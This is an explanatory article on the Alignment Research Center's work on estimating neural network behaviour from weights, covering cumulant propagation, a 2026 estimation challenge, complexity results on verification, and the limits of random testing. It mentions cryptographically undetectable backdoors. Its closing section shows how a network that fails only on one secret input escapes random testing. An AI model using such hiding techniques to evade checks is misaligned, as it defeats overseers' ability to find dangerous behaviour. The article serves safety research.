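For c = 0.1, the two terms shown give 0.0258, which is correct to four decimal places. In a random network of width n, the covariance between different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 for a width of 256, so the omitted terms become negligible as n grows. But the covariance of a neuron with itself is 1. The first two terms then give 0.330 instead of the true 0.341, and this error does not shrink in wider layers. Wu and colleagues therefore handle this case separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, the method's error stopped falling as width increased.

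### How it compares with sampling

Here the weights are fixed and the average is over inputs, so the result applies to one particular network. The infinite-width theories described earlier instead fix an input and average over random weights.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of a given depth, cumulant propagation can reach a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The theorem applies to networks with random weights and polynomial activations instead of ReLU, and only when ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². The error bound is an average over random networks, so the error for a particular network can be larger.

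The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested its method on ReLU networks of width 256, using 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four, they beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and in some cases needed fewer than a hundredth as many operations. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code, according to the paper.

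The advantage of cumulant propagation over sampling is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network to output 1 if a signal exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was the probability of this event. They gave the third-order method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. If the event has a probability of 1.8 in a million, there is about a 99% chance that none of the 5,695 samples contains it, and sampling then estimates zero. If one sample does contain it, the estimate is about 100 times too high. The typical error of cumulant propagation at this probability was under 30%. It remained more accurate than sampling and three other methods until the events were nearly 100 times rarer. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, white-box methods, which use the weights, also beat naive sampling in ARC's earlier work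 on rare events.

ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. If a dangerous behaviour is rare enough, ordinary training may include no example of it and so never correct it. An estimate of the behaviour's probability has a slope with respect to every weight, so training could reduce the probability without an example. In a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by following the slopes of an estimated loss. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may get worse as training makes the weights less random.

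### The 2026 estimation challenge

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to find better ways to estimate the average output of each neuron in a random network from the network's weights. AIcrowd sets a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, within which entrants may use any method, including sampling. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that cumulant propagation breaks down as depth grows, but strongly predicts that the best possible algorithms will avoid sampling.

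So far, the results depend on the shape of the network. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of width 256, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Several leading entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set spread very evenly over all directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports that using such a set gave a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference.

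*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the entries, covers one team that submitted both kinds of method. The team's cumulant-based entry scored about 18 times worse than its entry based on evenly spread inputs. However, the better entry was a hybrid that corrected its samples with an analytical estimate of the signals at the ninth layer, which lowered its error by 17.6%. The survey also describes another entrant's proof that, in an idealised version of the problem, no other fixed set of inputs of the same size can be more than about 0.02% better, if every input counts positively towards the average. Larger gains in accuracy would therefore probably have to come from using the weights of the particular network.

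Some critics of ARC's principle argue that using a network's structure helps whether or not a method also samples. The hybrid entry, for example, combines the two. ARC replies that a mechanistic method could use any structure that a clever sampling scheme uses. Phase 1 does not settle this disagreement, because the principle concerns the best possible method. However, nobody has shown that a mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep random networks.

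Phase 2 uses networks with 16 layers of width 1,024, which the organisers chose to make cumulant methods more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports that a third-order version of cumulant propagation beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on these networks. The published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the allowed budget, but the entry used about a quarter of it. Part of the improvement came from approximating the fourth-order cumulants from the covariances, with one fitted number per layer. This approximation roughly halved the error, but 504aldo does not know why it works. The figures are the entrant's own, and a language model wrote all the code, but the entry ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September.

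This reversal fits a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that the method's squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. L/n is 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2, so the limit for a third-order method (K = 3) is 512 times lower in Phase 2. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model has an even lower ratio, as calculated earlier, so if the same rule applied to transformers, training would be a bigger obstacle than depth.

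All these scores are provisional because, in early October, the organisers were still re-running the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks, and Phase 2 does not close until 17 October. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) also offer separate prizes for ideas that improve understanding, and say that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

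### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the cumulants it leaves out are usually small, but training can make particular high-order cumulants important. Suppose two signals are randomly +1 or −1, and a third is their product. Every pair of signals is uncorrelated, so a method that stops at covariances puts the chance that all three are +1 at 1/8. The true chance is 1/4. If there are ten signals and the last is the product of the other nine, the connection appears only in a tenth-order cumulant. A layer of width 256 has about 10²⁴ of these, far too many to calculate.

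The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, as test cases for full understanding. The networks ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and are trained to output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these has ten weights and must pick the smaller of two numbers. An idealised version has two hidden neurons, which compute max(0, second − first) and max(0, first − second). If the numbers are 3 and then 1, the neurons hold 0 and 2, and the network chooses the second position. The trained network does almost the same, but in some cases it weights the two numbers slightly unequally, by about one part in 2,048. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as accurate.

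ARC also used this network to illustrate *surprise accounting*, a stricter test of an explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, so a fact with a 1 in 2 chance of being true by luck counts as 1 bit, and one with a 1 in 1,024 chance counts as 10. The total includes the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC considers an explanation complete if the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

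For the ten-weight network, checking the sign of every weight and the size of four of them takes 14 bits. Four comparisons between coefficients take another 4 bits. In two regions of the input space, the two coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048, which adds 11 bits per region. The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the error rate was calculated nearly exactly. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about 40 bits of selection, so it is fairly confident that it fully understands this network.

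The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to estimate this accuracy roughly as well as sampling does, and thinks it more or less understands the network. The one after that has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One, for example, holds approximately the largest number so far, excluding the latest. This was enough to design a different network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC could not turn its partial explanation into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

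ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and has set the problem as an open challenge. It suggests testing a method by adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially, then averaging the squared error over many noised copies. A successful method would therefore have to predict how random weight changes affect this network's accuracy, which is currently possible only by running it.

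### ARC's proposed route, and the doubts about it

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so results for random networks are part of the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that follows training and updates the advice after every gradient step, so that the advice always identifies which high-order cumulants matter. The advice could take the form of a description of the structure that training has added, such that the weights look like a random draw from all weights with that structure. Cumulant propagation, or something like it, would handle the part that is still random. The estimator would not need to produce anything a person could read, and ARC says "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

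Nobody has yet demonstrated the inductive step, and the main reason for scepticism is scale. ARC has put substantial effort into the 432-weight network without fully understanding it, and an 8-billion-weight model is about 19 million times larger. The difficulty is in finding the structure, so faster computers would not be enough. ARC agrees that understanding networks with a few hundred weights will probably have to become easy before anyone can fully understand a language model.

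ARC also doubts its own suggestion for the form of the advice. A network might first put its weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The useful structure could then be in the function's output, and a short description of the weights might not capture it.

Real inputs are a further problem. The experiments with random networks used inputs from a bell curve, whose cumulants are known exactly, but no such formula exists for the text people give to a language model. Wu and colleagues list among their open problems the case where inputs are available only as examples. They also cite 2022 work in which Fischer and colleagues measured the means and covariances of real images and used them to train small networks, including classifiers of handwritten digits. Those calculations left out cumulants above the second order, so they would miss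 connections like the one among the three signals above.

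## What is computationally hard to explain or guarantee

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not managed to explain a network with 432 weights. Better methods might solve this problem, or it might take more computation than anyone will ever have. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need, can help distinguish these cases. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly.

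NP-hardness describes the worst case. An NP-hard problem can have many easy instances, as long as no method is quick on all of them.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

To verify a network is to prove that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that for ReLU networks it is NP-complete (in NP and also NP-hard) to decide whether such an input exists. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The aim of the puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause lists three conditions, and at least one of them must be true. For example:

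(A or B or C), (not A or B or not C), (not B or C or D)

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not A" becomes 1 − A. If a, b and c are the three conditions of a clause, a single ReLU neuron is enough to compute

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if any of the conditions is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum over all the clauses.

| A, B, C, D | Values of the three clauses | Output |
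|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

The puzzle has a solution if and only if some combination of zeros and ones makes the network output 3. A quick way to verify any network would therefore be a quick way to solve any such puzzle. Four variables have only 16 combinations to check, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰.

The inputs of a real network can also take values between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, the conditions in each clause add up to 1.5, and the network reports a solution even when the puzzle has none. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that these neurons don't work. They repaired the proof by requiring that, for every input x,

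max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ = 0

which is true only if x is 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses then needs only 600 ReLUs. In deeper networks, the problem stays NP-hard even if every weight is one of three numbers (one negative, one positive and zero).

The difficulty comes from not knowing which ReLUs are on. Once we fix which ones are on, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly find a suitable input or show that none exists. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

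Neither paper considers weight changes, but the argument extends to them with a small addition to the network. If the network's input is fixed at 1 and feeds one new neuron per variable, each through a weight of ½ that may change by up to ½, the new neurons can output any numbers between 0 and 1, just as the free inputs could. It is therefore also NP-hard to decide whether some allowed change to these weights produces a given output. Bounds that multiply layer norms are quick to compute because they need not be exact.

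### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the steepest slope that any input can produce. It is hard to compute exactly because the network has a different slope for each on/off pattern of its units. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that the exact computation is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

The network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) returns the absolute value of x. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but both of its layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2. The product is too high because it allows for both neurons being on at once, which never happens. Scaman and Virmaux estimate how large this error can get in deep networks. In an idealised case, where each matrix stretches one random direction far more than the others, taking account of the ReLUs lowers the bound by a factor of about π at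 each nonlinear step, or about 100 in total for five layers.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant can be as hard as computing it exactly. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) showed that, for two common ways of measuring distance, it is hard to approximate the constant even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), a later result implies that no fast algorithm can approximate it within any factor for networks with two hidden layers in general, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. This is because an estimate within any factor of the true value would reveal whether the constant is zero, which is already hard to decide.

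### The smallest circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how hard it is to find circuits in networks made of plain layers, like the feed-forward steps of a transformer. They treated a circuit as a subset of the neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed, either for a single input or for all inputs.

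A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten neurons, far too many to try. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the search for a circuit are NP-hard, even for shallow networks. For many versions, even finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size is intractable. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs can be harder still, because checking a candidate requires comparing it with the network on every input.

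Removing neurons one at a time does not always find the smallest set that gives the same output. Suppose three neurons contribute 5, 3 and −3 to an output of 5. Removing any one of them changes the output, so all three seem necessary, but the first neuron alone also gives 5.

Adolfi and colleagues found that a more modest goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is tractable. Such a circuit is sufficient to produce the network's output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it, though it may contain superfluous ones. To find one, we can remove neurons in any order until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most one run of the network per neuron. The circuit shows one place where an intervention would break the behaviour, but it may be nearly as large as the network. These theorems concern subsets of neurons, so they do not directly apply to parameter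 decomposition, which splits the weights in other ways.

### What one pass through a transformer can compute

Complexity theory also sets limits on what a transformer can compute, whatever its weights. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and its numerical precision grows at most with the logarithm of the text's length, then everything it computes in one forward pass is in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of sequential steps and a number of gates that grows at most as a power of the input's length. The circuits use simple logic gates and gates that test whether enough of their inputs are 1.

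Most researchers believe that tracking the positions of five cups through a long list of swaps is a problem outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. A model that writes down the new order after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that writing out intermediate steps extends what transformers can compute. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input's length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

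This limit helps to explain why language models do better on long calculations when they write out their working. It isn't enough to work out what a particular trained model computes. The theorem is about texts with no maximum length, and for any fixed maximum, a large enough network could in principle store a table of all the answers. The limit is also the same for every setting of the weights, so training, rounding or editing them does not change it. A model can also fail at tasks well inside TC⁰ because training did not find suitable weights.

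A limit on what networks can compute does not make them easy to verify either. The puzzle network above has the same depth for puzzles of any size. It only checks a proposed solution, which is easy, but verifying the network requires finding a solution or showing that none exists.

### Does a surprising property always have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its hope of explaining neural networks on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about circuits made of logic gates. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits and is reversible, so no two inputs give the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

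A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have this property by chance. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. If the outputs behave as if independent, the chance of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones.

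According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice and either accepts or rejects. Some advice makes the program accept for every circuit with property P, but no advice does so for 99% of random circuits. The advice for the bit-flipping circuit could be a statement that the circuit flips every bit.

The conjecture allows the program to accept some circuits that lack the property. ARC estimates that a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having property P, so the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. The program therefore has to accept circuits on evidence that falls short of proof. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt this equality, which would mean that every "no"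 answer to a problem in NP also has a short proof.

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that, if true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that a slightly weaker form of the conjecture, together with one further assumption, implies much stronger forms. If the conjecture turns out to be false, ARC says it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC reorganised its work in 2025 around the more concrete goal of beating random sampling.

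### A version for neural networks

In October 2025, Dunbar and Aaronson, in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed using random neural networks instead of logic circuits. This works only if a random network treats different inputs almost independently, which ordinary ReLU networks do not. By the paper's formula, ten layers of a very wide ReLU network raise the correlation between two inputs from 0.5 to about 0.90. Subtracting a constant from ReLU, so that its average over a bell curve is zero, makes the correlation fall to about 0.05 instead. Dunbar and Aaronson show that correlations shrink toward zero with depth exactly when the nonlinear step has this zero average, as the S-shaped function tanh does.

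Their conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and width n. The surprising property is that no input made up of +1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. As worded, this property isn't rare enough. Each output is as likely to be negative as positive, so a given input makes them all negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, so on average one of them makes every output negative. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property by chance, and no program can accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. This calculation is not in the paper, and the problem looks easy to repair. If only the first half of the outputs had to be negative, the property for n = 20 would be about as rare as ARC's is for n = 10.

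Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They also point out a gap in its foundations. Other researchers have shown that the outputs of random reversible circuits depend on one another only to an exponentially small degree. For neural networks, the known bound on this dependence shrinks only as a power of the width, and an exponentially small bound may require exponentially wide networks. Even a proof of a repaired conjecture would cover only random networks, not trained ones. Dunbar and Aaronson would treat a proof as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, and a refutation as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common.

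### Are trained networks easier?

Researchers often respond to hardness results by arguing that trained networks are not arbitrary. Networks are not trained to encode the hardest possible logic problems, and training may favour structure that makes analysis easier.

Some evidence from small networks supports this. Katz and colleagues verified several properties of 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their program could ignore many of the ReLUs, which made the search at least ten times smaller. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports bounds that almost matched the true Lipschitz constant for networks trained on handwritten digits. But a single layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama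 3 model has 14,336 feed-forward units, and success with 300 ReLUs does not show how the amount of computation grows with network size.

Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic, and suggest that real problems are at least as hard as the worst-case theory indicates. They cite experiments in which methods for finding circuits gave conflicting results or returned circuits that did not reproduce the model's behaviour. But poor search methods could also have caused these failures.

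The reply also fails when someone wants a network to be hard to analyse. Dunbar and Aaronson cite work showing that cryptography can disguise a model's workings in the worst case, including a 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors.

Ordinary training could also produce hard cases by making a model more capable. Suppose a language model reliably checks solutions to logic puzzles. Deciding whether any continuation of a prompt containing a puzzle would make the model answer "correct" then requires deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. Verification may therefore be hard even when the weights are ordinary, because the difficulty depends on the question as well as the network.

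Researchers could test the reply by training networks of increasing size on the same task and measuring how long it takes to verify the same property in each. If the time grew as a modest power of network size over a wide range, that would support the reply for this task. If it grew exponentially with every known method, the reply would look much weaker, although a better method might still exist. Refuting the reply would require a proof that the problem is hard for typical networks produced by ordinary training, and none of the results above proves this.

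### What testing can rule out

When verification is too expensive, developers can test a model on random inputs. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that N independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN) for small p. This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. After N clean trials, a failure rate of up to about

3/N

therefore remains possible at 95% confidence. For example, 10,000 clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 300 failures a day for a model that answers a million requests a day. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the developers would need about 3 million clean trials. This gap is one reason for ARC's interest in estimating the probability of rare events from the weights.

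The rule assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. After the weights change, the old tests no longer count unless something else limits how much the change can affect the outputs.

Random trials also give little protection against someone who searches for failures. Suppose a network encodes a puzzle with 50 binary variables and a single solution, and fails only when the input is that solution. It then fails on one of about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, so a tester would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ random trials without a failure to rule out that failure rate. Someone who knows the solution can make the network fail on the first attempt.
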